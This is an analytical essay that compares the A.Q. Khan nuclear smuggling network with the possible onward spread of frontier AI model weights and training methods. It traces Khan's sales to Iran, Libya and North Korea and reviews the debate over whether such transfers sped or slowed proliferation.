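# The A.Q. Khan network and the spread of frontier AI models: would one secret success multiply faster than a first bomb?

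## What is secondary proliferation, and what would be its counterpart in AI?

Secondary proliferation occurs when a state or group that acquired a weapons capability late or illicitly passes it on. The best-known case is Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the 1970s for URENCO, a British, Dutch and German partnership that enriches uranium. Khan left in 1976 with stolen centrifuge designs and a list of about a hundred companies that supplied the parts, according to *Dr. Khan's Nuclear WalMart* (Clary, 2004). Both helped Pakistan make its bomb material. Khan and a circle of middlemen later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

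A similar question arises for artificial intelligence. Researchers have drafted international agreements that would halt the development of the most capable AI systems. Any such agreement has to account for a state that signs it and continues in secret. If that state succeeded, how many others would soon have the same system? A country that wanted the bomb needed years, factories and usually some outside help, even after others had shown that it could be done. A trained AI model is a set of computer files that can be copied quickly, but someone still has to steal the files or hand them over.

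### Making a bomb and making a model

A nuclear explosive needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. A reactor creates it inside uranium fuel, and a chemical plant then has to dissolve the spent fuel and extract it, which is called reprocessing. North Korea first took the plutonium route. Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, describe a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and a small reactor that North Korea built there on a 1950s British design, using published technical literature. They estimate the reactor's output at roughly one weapon's worth of plutonium a year.

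The other route begins with uranium ore. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The kind that can, uranium-235, makes up about 0.7 per cent, and raising that share is called enrichment. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two because they are the same element, so enrichment plants use the very slight difference in their mass. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards. One machine achieves little, so engineers link many of them in a centrifuge cascade, where each stage feeds slightly richer gas to the next. Most power reactors need only a few per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers want around 90.

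Enrichment is the hard step because the centrifuges must spin at great speed for long periods without failing. Pakistan's early centrifuges did fail, and Clary cites a Western intelligence official who said that breakdowns had devastated the first cascades within five years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes enrichment capacity as the key determinant of "breakout time", the shortest time in which a state could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon.

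A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. In training, a developer feeds the network very large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Much of that pays for compute, meaning chips and processing power. The weights are the lasting product of this spending, and anyone who has them and suitable chips can run the model.

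Running a model means putting new input through weights that no longer change. This takes far less compute than training, which is the main reason to worry about copies. The gap has narrowed somewhat, at least for users who want the best results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training and from extra computation at the time of use. A copied model may therefore need a good deal of hardware to perform as well as it did for its maker.

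Training methods, meaning the techniques, code, data recipes and know-how used to make a model, are a separate asset from its weights. Whoever has the methods can make the next model, which the weights alone do not allow. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis by Barnett of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half had required less computing capacity than eight high-end chips provide. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones fail takes much more computing capacity. A rival can also recover part of a model's capability by training another model on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

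### First bombs and covert successes

Braun and Chyba use the term "second-tier proliferation" for transfers from suppliers outside the two formal groups of nuclear exporters, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Zangger Committee. First-tier suppliers are states that belong to either group, or firms within those states. By this definition, the theft from URENCO was first-tier proliferation and Khan's later sales were second-tier. Braun and Chyba were alarmed by the prospect of "proliferation rings", in which developing countries trade weapons technology among themselves without relying on the established suppliers. Such trade would reduce the cost of a bomb and the time needed to get one. It would also make proliferation harder to detect early enough for a response to prevent the harm.

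The membership test does not carry over to AI, because there is no equivalent club of model exporters, but a test based on how the supplier acquired the capability can still be applied. That test would cover a state that stole a frontier model and gave it to an ally, or one that built a model in breach of an agreement and then sold it. Each such act is an onward transfer, whether by sale, gift, public release or theft. When one new holder leads to several more, the result is a proliferation cascade, a term unrelated to centrifuge cascades.

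A first bomb is a state's first nuclear weapon. Pakistan's is the main case, and the sequence of first bombs that began with the United States in 1945 is a second baseline. The date of a first bomb can be uncertain. According to Clary, Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s, and Khan told an Indian journalist in 1987 that the country could build one, but Pakistan did not test a nuclear device until 1998. Any figure for how quickly its technology spread depends on which of these dates we count from.

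The AI counterpart is a covert AI success, meaning a model of prohibited or strategically decisive capability made in secret and in breach of an agreement. It is hypothetical, since no such agreement is in force. Scher works from a draft agreement that would restrict both chips and research, and lists among its likely violators a state with hidden data centres, in effect a secret Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the extreme case of a strategically decisive capability, an AI that gives one state a "strategic monopoly" by upsetting even the nuclear balance.

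This threshold is much less clear than the nuclear one. Inspectors can measure enrichment as a percentage, and a test explosion is hard to dispute. AI capabilities are difficult to verify, as Scher points out, and evaluators cannot currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A government might therefore cross the threshold without being sure that it had.

### What can pass from one holder to the next

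An onward transfer can involve the finished product, the means of producing it, the knowledge behind it, or the people who have that knowledge. Each leaves the recipient with a different amount of work to do.

| What passes | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | A working bomb | A copy of the weights |
| Means of production | Centrifuges, parts, whole enrichment plants | Chips and data centres for training |
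| Knowledge | Centrifuge drawings, warhead designs, lists of suppliers | Training methods |
| People | Engineers who have built and run the machines | Researchers who have trained frontier models |

The pairing is an inference, and writers on AI disagree about where chips belong in it. Sastry and colleagues liken training to enrichment, a single chip to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, which would make chips a material rather than a machine. The centrifuge is the closer match for a study of transfers, because chips, like centrifuges, stay behind when their product is taken elsewhere. The match is imperfect, though, because a model needs chips every time it runs, while a bomb does not need a centrifuge to explode.

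People matter because they carry tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and isn't contained in drawings or code. Few people have this knowledge in AI, though estimates of how many differ widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) refers to hundreds to thousands of experts able to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication, while Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable figure for researchers relevant to the frontier.

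This row may not stay separate from the others. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and Scher argues that once models are good enough at it, most AI research will need compute but no human experts. A stolen copy of such a model would be a finished product that could also do the work of a research staff, which nothing in the nuclear column can do.

Khan sold the kinds of items in the middle two rows, along with some expertise. A summary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists centrifuge design information, centrifuges, entire enrichment plants and a nuclear weapon design. The list does not include a finished bomb, and there is no record of any state selling one, although Braun and Chyba report American fears that North Korea might. Khan's customers bought the chance to make weapon material themselves, but they still had to assemble the machines and keep them running.

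Like software, the designs were easy to copy. Many of the documents that inspectors found in Libya were, in Clary's words, "copies of copies of copies". Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, made a similar point when an interviewer asked how the technology could have left without his knowledge: "Nuclear technology is in computers, on paper and in the minds of people." But Sastry and colleagues draw on historical studies to argue that access to weapon designs is often not enough for proliferation, and they see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. Someone with moderate expertise in machine learning who obtained the weights could bypass the enormous computation used to produce them.

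Copied weights are therefore as easy to duplicate as a blueprint and are also the finished product, a combination absent from the nuclear case. The seller also keeps its own copy, whereas a state that sold a bomb would have one fewer. No one can undo the transfer, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, after release, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe publicly available weights as "irreversibly proliferated". A secret sale to one buyer would be less drastic than publication, but the buyer could copy the files again.

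### The nuclear comparison in AI research

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Some study the early years, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible but nobody had built one. Others deal with strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, or domestic safety regulation. The recurring episodes are the Manhattan Project, the failed American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and the later treaties and inspections. Khan's network is not among the cases Hatz discusses, so comparing it with the spread of AI models relies largely on inference from separate bodies of evidence.

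Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, that it is developing quickly and unpredictably, and that governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts most of these differences but still finds the comparison useful. Even if the two technologies are not closely alike, nuclear history supplies concepts for describing rivalry, provides warnings of what will fail, and makes ambitious proposals thinkable.

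That defence works well for a question about the speed of spread, where the difference between a file and a factory is what is being studied. The objection about private companies is also somewhat weaker here. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*, a commentary from a London defence institute, describes the network as a hybrid of state and non-state proliferators, which makes it more like the AI industry than the superpower programmes are. The small sample is a harder problem. Hatz repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's caution that nuclear history amounts to a single case, and Khan's three known customers add little to it.

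Nuclear knowledge also spread quickly in the 1940s, and producing nuclear material took up much of the time that followed. Hatz summarises Ord's work on how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas behind a powerful AI would leak and rival teams would remain close behind.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) names diffusion speed as the key difference between nuclear technology and AI, because fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread easily once someone releases the weights or the know-how reaches open communities. But a state that had built a forbidden model in secret would have released nothing, so how easily it can be copied would matter only after someone stole it or the state found a reason to share it.

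## How did Pakistan's enrichment technology reach Iran, Libya and North Korea?

Pakistan's centrifuges began with documents that Khan's employers asked him to translate. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that did contract work for the Dutch partner in URENCO, and within a week he was visiting the consortium's enrichment plant at Almelo. *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) gives these dates. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, published it a year and a half after Khan's public confession. It is still the most convenient outline, but later reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, have superseded it on several points.

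### What Khan took from URENCO

Late in 1974 URENCO's Dutch partner gave Khan German papers on the consortium's more advanced centrifuges to translate, and he worked on them unsupervised for 16 days. *Part 1: the Khan Affair*, a summary of a file in the British National Archives, attributes this to a misunderstanding over his clearance, which did not cover secret work on the URENCO project. He also took documents home, where his wife helped with the translation, and he asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings for him. On this evidence, the Dutch gave Khan much of the technology, so the usual statement that he stole it is only partly right. The file may be harsh on the Dutch because it records the view of Britain, another URENCO partner. Breivik and Toft (2007), in *The A. Q. Khan network*, a study for Norway's defence research institute, found that the consortium, the contractor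 and the Dutch authorities each blamed one of the others.

There is no sign that Khan took the job to spy. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. According to Breivik and Toft, he was told that Pakistan would want him but that he should stay in the Netherlands for a while and learn more. By October 1975 the Dutch authorities were worried enough to have FDO move him off enrichment work. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with his copied blueprints and list of suppliers. He called the trip a holiday and later resigned effective March 1976, which probably explains why Clary dates his departure to 1976.

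Accounts differ on which blueprints Khan had. Laufer traces the P-1, Pakistan's first centrifuge, to a German machine, while other investigators describe it as Dutch. The faster P-2 was based on a separate German design, the most sophisticated that URENCO had at the time.

Even with the blueprints, Pakistan still needed outside information and parts. After his return, Khan kept asking former colleagues for information, sometimes through go-betweens. Pakistan had started trying to buy parts before he left the Netherlands. In August 1975, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company for equipment to control centrifuge motors. Two Dutch firms later supplied 6,200 unfinished steel rotor tubes. The Dutch government asked them to refuse the order but had no export ban it could invoke.

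In July 1976 Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory and full control of enrichment. Khan's plant at Kahuta first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, less than two and a half years after he left the Netherlands. The process worked, but the plant was not yet supplying bomb material, and Breivik and Toft do not count it as fully operational until 1984.

### How an import business began to export

Pakistan's industry could not make centrifuges without outside help, so Khan in effect ran a large import business, staffed by people he knew. Henk Slebos, a Dutch dealer, had met him at university in Delft. Heinz Mebus, a German engineer, was a friend from his student days in Berlin. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai whom Laufer calls Khan's chief lieutenant, became involved through a contract to sell air conditioning to Khan's laboratory. Tahir is also one of the main witnesses, because Malaysian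 police questioned him and the country's Inspector General of Police (2004) published a summary of what he said. The summary describes a loose network with no head or fixed hierarchy. Tahir had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but the description fits what later investigators found, a network of friends, relatives and business partners who dealt with one another in person.

In the mid-1980s Pakistan began to replace its P-1 centrifuges with P-2s. This left Khan with surplus P-1 parts from Kahuta, and eventually whole used machines, that he could sell at once. Around the same time, by Laufer's account, he started ordering about twice as many components as the Pakistani programme required. The extra components came through suppliers, shippers and front companies that already worked for him, so he did not have to build a separate export organisation. Albright and Hinderstein (2006),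 in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, point out that exports also brought new business to his foreign partners.

During the 1990s Khan became more of a broker. He bought equipment in one country and resold it in another, and some of it never passed through Pakistan. Dubai was the hub because it had a free-trade zone with few meaningful controls. Most of the items inspectors later found in Libya had come through Dubai, some more than once.

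Khan's laboratory disclosed some of its knowledge without selling it. From 1987, its scientists published papers on centrifuge design and assembly that Western governments would have classified. Breivik and Toft interpret the papers mainly as an announcement that Pakistan had mastered the technology, while Albright and Hinderstein suspect that they were also advertising. The laboratory reportedly advertised openly at an arms fair in Karachi in November 2000, where its stand had a brochure of nuclear-related products, although Pakistani intelligence denied that the brochure was genuine.

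### The first customers, 1984 to 1996

Khan's first known offer went to Libya, although Iran was the first country known to take delivery. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), Khan met a senior Libyan official in January 1984, explained what a centrifuge programme would need, and offered to sell the technology. Libya declined because it lacked the trained people and the industry. The agency pieced this together only in 2007 and 2008, after members of the network talked. Libya had omitted all its dealings with Khan before 1995 from the history it gave inspectors in 2003. Laufer's timeline, which predates these disclosures, dates the start of the Libyan trade to 1997.

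Iran tried openly to buy reactors and other nuclear technology from several countries, mostly without success. Its officials told IAEA inspectors that in the mid-1980s it decided to buy enrichment technology on the black market (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions*, 2007). On 28 February 1987 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote to the prime minister about the purchase, and the prime minister endorsed it five days later. The only surviving record of the sellers' offer is one handwritten page. Breivik and Toft write that the offer covered complete centrifuges, parts, drawings, and equipment for turning uranium gas into metal and casting it, which is a step towards a bomb.

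Laufer reports a deal for help in building a plant of 50,000 P-1 centrifuges. Iran maintains that it took only drawings, specifications and some components of two dismantled P-1 centrifuges. The IAEA judged Iran's account "consistent" with its other information. In the agency's usage, this means that the account agrees with everything the inspectors know, a stronger finding than "not inconsistent", which means that they have too little evidence to confirm it and nothing credible against it. Someone may have planned the larger deal, but the IAEA's account of what arrived in 1987 does not support it.

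Many of the papers connected with the 1987 offer dated from the late 1970s to the mid-1980s (IAEA, 2005), so Iran was buying records from roughly the period when Pakistan got its own centrifuges to work. The papers included a 15-page description of how to make uranium metal and cast it into hemispheres. Iran told the inspectors that it had never asked for this document.

Khan's talks with Libya resumed in late 1989 and this time led to an agreement. In January 1991 Libya received P-1 drawings and some components, but no complete centrifuge. Its officials thought the information was worth less than they had paid. The following year the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. The IAEA calls the Libyan account of this deal "not inconsistent" with its findings, the weaker of its two verdicts, because Libya could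 produce few documents.

The network found another buyer for the stored goods. By Iran's account, the network approached an Iranian company in 1993 with a new offer of enrichment technology. The IAEA could not confirm who had approached whom, but it concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the items delivered to Iran between 1994 and 1996. Tahir, however, told the police that in 1994 or 1995 Khan had him ship two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai, and that an Iranian paid about $3 million for them in cash, delivered in two briefcases. Both accounts can be true if Iran received a mixture of used Pakistani machines and undelivered Libyan orders.

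Estimates of how much Iran received are rough. Laufer estimates more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies up to 1995. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), put the mid-1990s deliveries at 500 P-1 centrifuges, some retired from Pakistan's programme and others made under contract. Pakistan's government claimed that nothing went to Iran after 1991. This is hard to believe because Iran, Tahir and the IAEA all describe later deliveries.

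To make up for the poor quality of its goods, the network gave Iran a full set of general P-2 drawings at a meeting in Dubai in 1996, as key members of the network confirmed to the IAEA. Sources disagree about whether Iran also received P-2 parts, but on present evidence it received only the drawings. Laufer lists some parts as arriving in 1994 or 1995 and connects them with Tahir's $3 million. But the police summary mentions only used centrifuge units from Pakistan, which Albright and Hinderstein identify as P-1s. A member of the network claimed that Iran had obtained P-2 components before 2002, when Iran says its P-2 work began, but the IAEA could not corroborate this, according to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington. By 2007 the agency had no credible evidence of a P-2 purchase in those years.

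The network stayed in contact with Iran after the deliveries. Iran told inspectors that the two sides held 13 official meetings between 1994 and 1999, some of them about technical problems.

### Offers to Iraq, Syria and Egypt

In October 1990, during the second round of talks with Libya, a man who said he represented Khan approached Iraq's intelligence service. Iraq had occupied Kuwait two months earlier and was under a UN embargo. According to an Iraqi memo dated 6 October, Khan would supply a bomb design, help Iraq enrich uranium and build the weapon, and obtain materials from Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai. UN inspectors found the memo in 1995 among papers at the farm of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law.

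Laufer writes that Iraq turned the offer down because it suspected a sting. But in the documents that Albright and Hinderstein describe, Iraq's weapons scientists suspected a trap and still advised the intelligence service to ask for a sample. They later told inspectors that none came. War followed within about three months, so the deal may have failed because time ran out. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making any offer, and the IAEA had not settled the matter when its inspectors left Iraq in 1998. Still, the terms closely resemble what Libya bought ten years later, which is some reason to think the memo is authentic.

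Khan's dealings with Syria and Egypt are less well documented. Laufer records a suspicion that Khan met a top Syrian official in Beirut in the mid-1990s to offer help with a centrifuge plant. Pakistani investigators reportedly found that his middlemen had made Syria an offer but delivered nothing. Breivik and Toft cite a contrary claim from a 2006 US congressional hearing that the CIA had disclosed a sale to Syria, but they don't specify what Khan allegedly sold. Egypt apparently turned down an offer.

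Khan visited 18 countries between 1997 and 2003, and some of the visits may have been to suppliers. Albright and Hinderstein leave open the possibility that some components workshops made for Libya went instead to an unidentified customer, so the network may have had buyers besides Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### North Korea

The North Korean transfers are the hardest to reconstruct. When Albright and Hinderstein wrote, the IAEA had no active investigation of them and North Korea denied having a centrifuge programme. The connection grew out of missile cooperation between Pakistan and North Korea, which began in 1992. Khan's laboratory was one of the laboratories responsible for that work, and Khan visited North Korea at least 13 times before his confession. Many analysts suspect that centrifuges were traded for missiles, which Pakistan's government has denied.

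Laufer puts the first nuclear transfers around 1997 but calls the date highly uncertain. Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, said they began on a small scale in 1998, and some American reports date them to as early as the mid-1980s. Accounts also differ on when the transfers ended, with Pakistan's government giving 2001 as the last year and Laufer's timeline showing them continuing through 2003.

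There is more agreement about the kinds of goods. In a written statement, Khan reportedly admitted to supplying discarded centrifuges, drawings, technical data and some uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Musharraf conceded in his 2006 memoirs that nuclear secrets had gone to North Korea, so there is little doubt that a transfer took place, but its size is disputed. Albright and Hinderstein think the evidence supports designs, a few sample centrifuges and lists of suppliers. Breivik and Toft cite a Pakistani official who spoke of orders for P-1 components between 1997 and 2000, and an American intelligence source who said the orders were enough for 2,000 centrifuges. The difference is large, because with only designs, samples and a supplier list, North Korea would have had to make or buy nearly every part itself.

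One later episode suggests that North Korea tried to buy centrifuge materials abroad. In April 2003, German authorities stopped a ship in the Suez Canal carrying metal tubing to North Korea, of a size that suited the outer casings of P-2 centrifuges. It isn't clear whether Khan's network had any part in the order.

### Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges

Libya came back to the network in 1995, and two years later it received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and components for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two P-2 machines as samples, one of them unfit to run with uranium gas. Libya then ordered 5,000 P-2s, later raised to 10,000, along with the piping, vacuum equipment and feed systems for a complete plant. Albright and Hinderstein date this order to the late 1990s. The IAEA places it after the samples arrived, and its date is more reliable because the agency had seen payment and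 shipping records.

Iran had bought mostly parts and documents, but Libya was buying a turnkey plant, which the seller would deliver ready to run, with training and technical help. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that 10,000 P-2 centrifuges could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten weapons a year. Khan reportedly received over $100 million from Libya, compared with the $3 million in Tahir's account of the sale to Iran.

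The network also supplied Libya with uranium hexafluoride for its centrifuges. Two small cylinders arrived in September 2000 and a large one in February 2001. Libya had discussed buying 20 tonnes but received about two, according to the IAEA.

Nobody has established where this gas came from. American intelligence pointed to North Korea because chemical traces on the outside of a container matched samples from the reactor site at Yongbyon. Critics replied that the traces showed only where the container had been. Tahir said Khan had told him of a consignment flown from Pakistan, which is hearsay, though from someone close to the deal. The IAEA compared impurities in the gas with its records of similar material and found no match. By 2008 it had traced the cylinders' route but not the origin of their contents. If the gas was North Korean, this would be the only known case of one of Khan's customers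 supplying nuclear material to another, but the evidence is too weak to count it as one.

### Who made the parts

A P-2 centrifuge has roughly 100 different components, so the order for 10,000 machines required about a million parts. Khan had lost his post at the laboratory in March 2001, and the network had in any case decided to make these machines outside Pakistan. The IAEA lists 13 countries as sources of components and equipment. It says the know-how came from a single source, while intermediaries coordinated the work and subcontracted the manufacturing. Albright and Hinderstein identify about half a dozen key workshops, each with a task that suited its equipment and materials.

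| Place | Task | Position by the end of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia (SCOPE) | Fixed aluminium parts | Four shipments sent to Dubai |
| Turkey | Motors and power supplies | Some parts shipped |
| South Africa (Tradefin) | Equipment to feed uranium gas in and draw it off; steel rotors | Equipment built; attempts at rotors failed |
| Spain and Italy | Machine tools and furnaces for a workshop in Libya | Much of it delivered |

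The Malaysian factory is the best documented of these. Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, was an oil-services company's new subsidiary and had about 30 permanent staff. Tahir brought it an order for what he said were components for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. He also recommended a technical consultant, Urs Tinner. Tinner's father, Friedrich, was a Swiss engineer who, according to the police, had done business with Khan since the 1980s. The staff noticed that Urs Tinner took back every drawing once a part was finished, and he told them he was protecting trade secrets. When Tinner left in October 2003, he reportedly took his computer's hard disk and his own personnel file.

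SCOPE made 14 types of component and sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The paperwork for another consignment named a second Dubai firm, Gulf Technical Industries, but Tinner had the goods sent to a third. Laufer lists Gulf Technical Industries and Tahir's own computer company as fronts for the network, although British and Emirati investigations of Gulf Technical's owners ended without a prosecution. SCOPE's records trace the goods only as far as Dubai, but Tahir sent them on to Libya. Western governments seized one of these cargoes from the ship BBC China in October 2003.

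Published figures for the contract disagree. Laufer writes that Tahir signed a $13 million contract for 25,000 components in December 2001. The Malaysian police valued the order at 13 million ringgit, about $3.4 million at the fixed exchange rate of the time. Since both figures are 13 million, someone probably mistook one currency for the other. The police figure is more likely to be right because they had the factory's books.

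The figure of 25,000 is also doubtful. The police inventory of SCOPE parts from the BBC China adds up to 25,442 pieces of nine types, so the figure may cover only that cargo rather than everything SCOPE made. Albright and Hinderstein credit the factory with 15 per cent of all the components meant for Libya. That percentage fits a count of component types, since SCOPE made 14 of roughly 100. Fifteen per cent of the individual pieces would be about 150,000, far above any other number on record.

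The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making. Malaysian nuclear specialists who looked at photographs of the seized parts could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge, which supports that finding. American officials reportedly doubted the police's conclusion, and the police were in a difficult position because the prime minister's son owned SCOPE's parent company. The arrangement did not require the managers to know, and a workshop that makes a few fixed parts and hands back the drawings has little information for guessing what machine they belong to.

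Dividing the work this way worked best for the simpler parts. Libya received large quantities of P-2 components from December 2002, but the IAEA found that none were rotating parts, which a centrifuge cannot work without. The network had also sold Libya a factory, code-named Workshop 1001, and seven or eight Libyan technicians went to Spain twice to learn to run one of its machines. The workshop was originally meant to make replacements and additional centrifuges once the first 10,000 had arrived. Albright and Hinderstein think it might have had to make whatever the network could not.

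### Designs on a disc

The information in the Libyan deal was much easier to deliver. In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya received drawings and instructions for a nuclear weapon, apparently a Chinese warhead from the 1960s whose design China had given to Pakistan. Some pages were handwritten notes from lectures by Chinese experts. The drawings covered all but a few per cent of the design. Libya told inspectors that it had done no work on the design.

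Breivik and Toft report that much of the Libyan material was also digital and fitted on one disc. Khan's partners could therefore give every customer the same files, though they had to find a new factory for each type of part. Albright and Hinderstein call this "virtual library" of designs and manufacturing manuals the key to the network's success, and thought it might outlast the people who assembled it.

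The IAEA had similar worries. Its inspectors learned that members of the network had held a substantial amount of information on making a nuclear weapon, some of it on computers. They also found that members had papers on machining uranium and testing weapon components, and that these papers were more up to date than a related document from Iran. The inspectors could seal the documents Libya surrendered, but they had no way of knowing how many other copies existed.

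## Did the transfers bring the buyers closer to a bomb?

Of Khan's three known customers, only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon. Its first test, in October 2006, used plutonium rather than enriched uranium. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon. Iran announced in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium at Natanz, 19 years after its first deal with the network. Libya, which paid the most, never ran an enrichment plant and gave up its programme in December 2003.

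| Buyer | First known delivery | Enrichment | Nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 | Announced in 2006 | No test |
| Libya | 1991 for drawings and some parts, 1997 for whole centrifuges | None | None |
| North Korea | About 1997, uncertain | Plant shown to visitors in 2010 | Plutonium device tested in 2006 |

We can't tell from these dates alone whether Khan's help mattered, because each country might have done better or worse without him. Some political scientists have argued that such transfers speed up proliferation, and others that Khan's transfers slowed it down.

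### Evidence that transfers speed proliferation

Braun and Chyba worried about proliferation rings, in which weak programmes could supply what the others lacked. Pakistan could offer centrifuges in exchange for missiles from North Korea, which wanted another route to bomb material after a 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production. By trading, each could skip years of development. Braun and Chyba expected such partners to eventually build their own factories and stop needing suppliers in the industrial countries, and export controls would then have little effect.

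That independence was still a long way off in 2004. Braun and Chyba themselves report that North Korea turned to a German company for British-made aluminium tubes, enough for about 4,000 centrifuges, and that Khan's network relied on European engineers throughout. Their article provides stronger evidence that the trade existed than that it had brought anyone closer to a bomb.

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, tested the general claim with statistics. His data cover 1945 to 2000, with one observation per country per year, 5,901 in all. He defines "sensitive nuclear assistance" as help with designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapon-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He counts twelve countries that received such assistance, including Iran, Libya and North Korea. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and three of them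 (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received this assistance.

Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a state without nuclear weapons will acquire them in a given year. Each factor in the model multiplies a baseline risk by *e* raised to the power of that factor's coefficient. His main coefficient for assistance is 2.09, so a state that had received help had about 8.1 times the risk of a similar state that had not, which Kroenig reports as an increase of 711 per cent.

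Many states in the full sample never wanted a bomb, which could distort the comparison. When Kroenig looked only at the 18 states with weapons programmes, the increase fell to 338 per cent. He also matched helped states with unhelped ones of similar wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. In that comparison, the helped states' risk was nearly thirteen times as high (a coefficient of 2.55).

The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to about 28 times for the full sample, and from barely above 1 to about 17 times among states with weapons programmes. His main model estimates the effects of nine explanatory variables from at most nine acquisitions. He reports that dropping any one of China, Israel and Pakistan leaves the findings intact, but dropping any two makes the effect of assistance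 statistically insignificant. Some of the coding is also debatable. His table lists Egypt as receiving French help with reprocessing in 1980, but his text cites Egypt as a country that failed because nobody would help it.

The result is also weak evidence about the effect of Khan's own sales. None of his three customers had acquired a weapon by 2000 under Kroenig's definition, so they enter the data as countries that received help without acquiring one. If anything, they lower the estimate. The positive result comes from governments that gave other governments a different kind of help from what Khan sold.

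France built Israel a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel had only a small research reactor in 1958 and could assemble a weapon by 1967. China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium and a bomb design between 1981 and 1986, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant they had helped with was fully operational. Khan's customers got mostly papers and parts, along with a few training sessions and meetings.

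Kroenig describes much of the bomb's history as a chain of such transfers. The Soviet Union helped China from 1958 to 1960, China helped Pakistan from 1981, and Pakistani technology reached Iran from 1987. He adds that North Korea may have helped Syria build a reactor between 2001 and 2007, which would make one of Khan's customers a supplier too, though not of centrifuges. The chain is a proliferation cascade in the sense used here, but a slow one, since two decades passed between the Soviet help to China and China's help to Pakistan.

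### The argument that Khan slowed his customers down

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, concludes that the spread of centrifuges slowed the buyers' programmes and was ultimately a success for nonproliferation. This was true even though he would most expect a transfer to succeed in the case of Khan's network, because Khan had a working programme behind him and offered almost everything a buyer could want. Montgomery had already argued in 2005 that countries without long experience of a weapons programme would struggle even with help.

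His case begins with the design, which URENCO had abandoned before Khan took the plans. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they left out the reasons for the designers' choices, such as why they chose a particular material or tolerance. An engineer who does not know why a tolerance is tight cannot tell which departures from the drawing are harmless. Pakistan had to work this out for itself, and its customers then received the same difficult machine, partly as used and broken components.

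The buyers were also poorly equipped to use what they received. Khan himself said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how." Montgomery says such countries lack absorption capacity, which is the money, industry and organisational maturity needed to put a technology to work. Pakistan, Libya and Iran were all slow to make parts at home, so they continued to depend on foreign suppliers. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was poor but could not test a new design until 2009.

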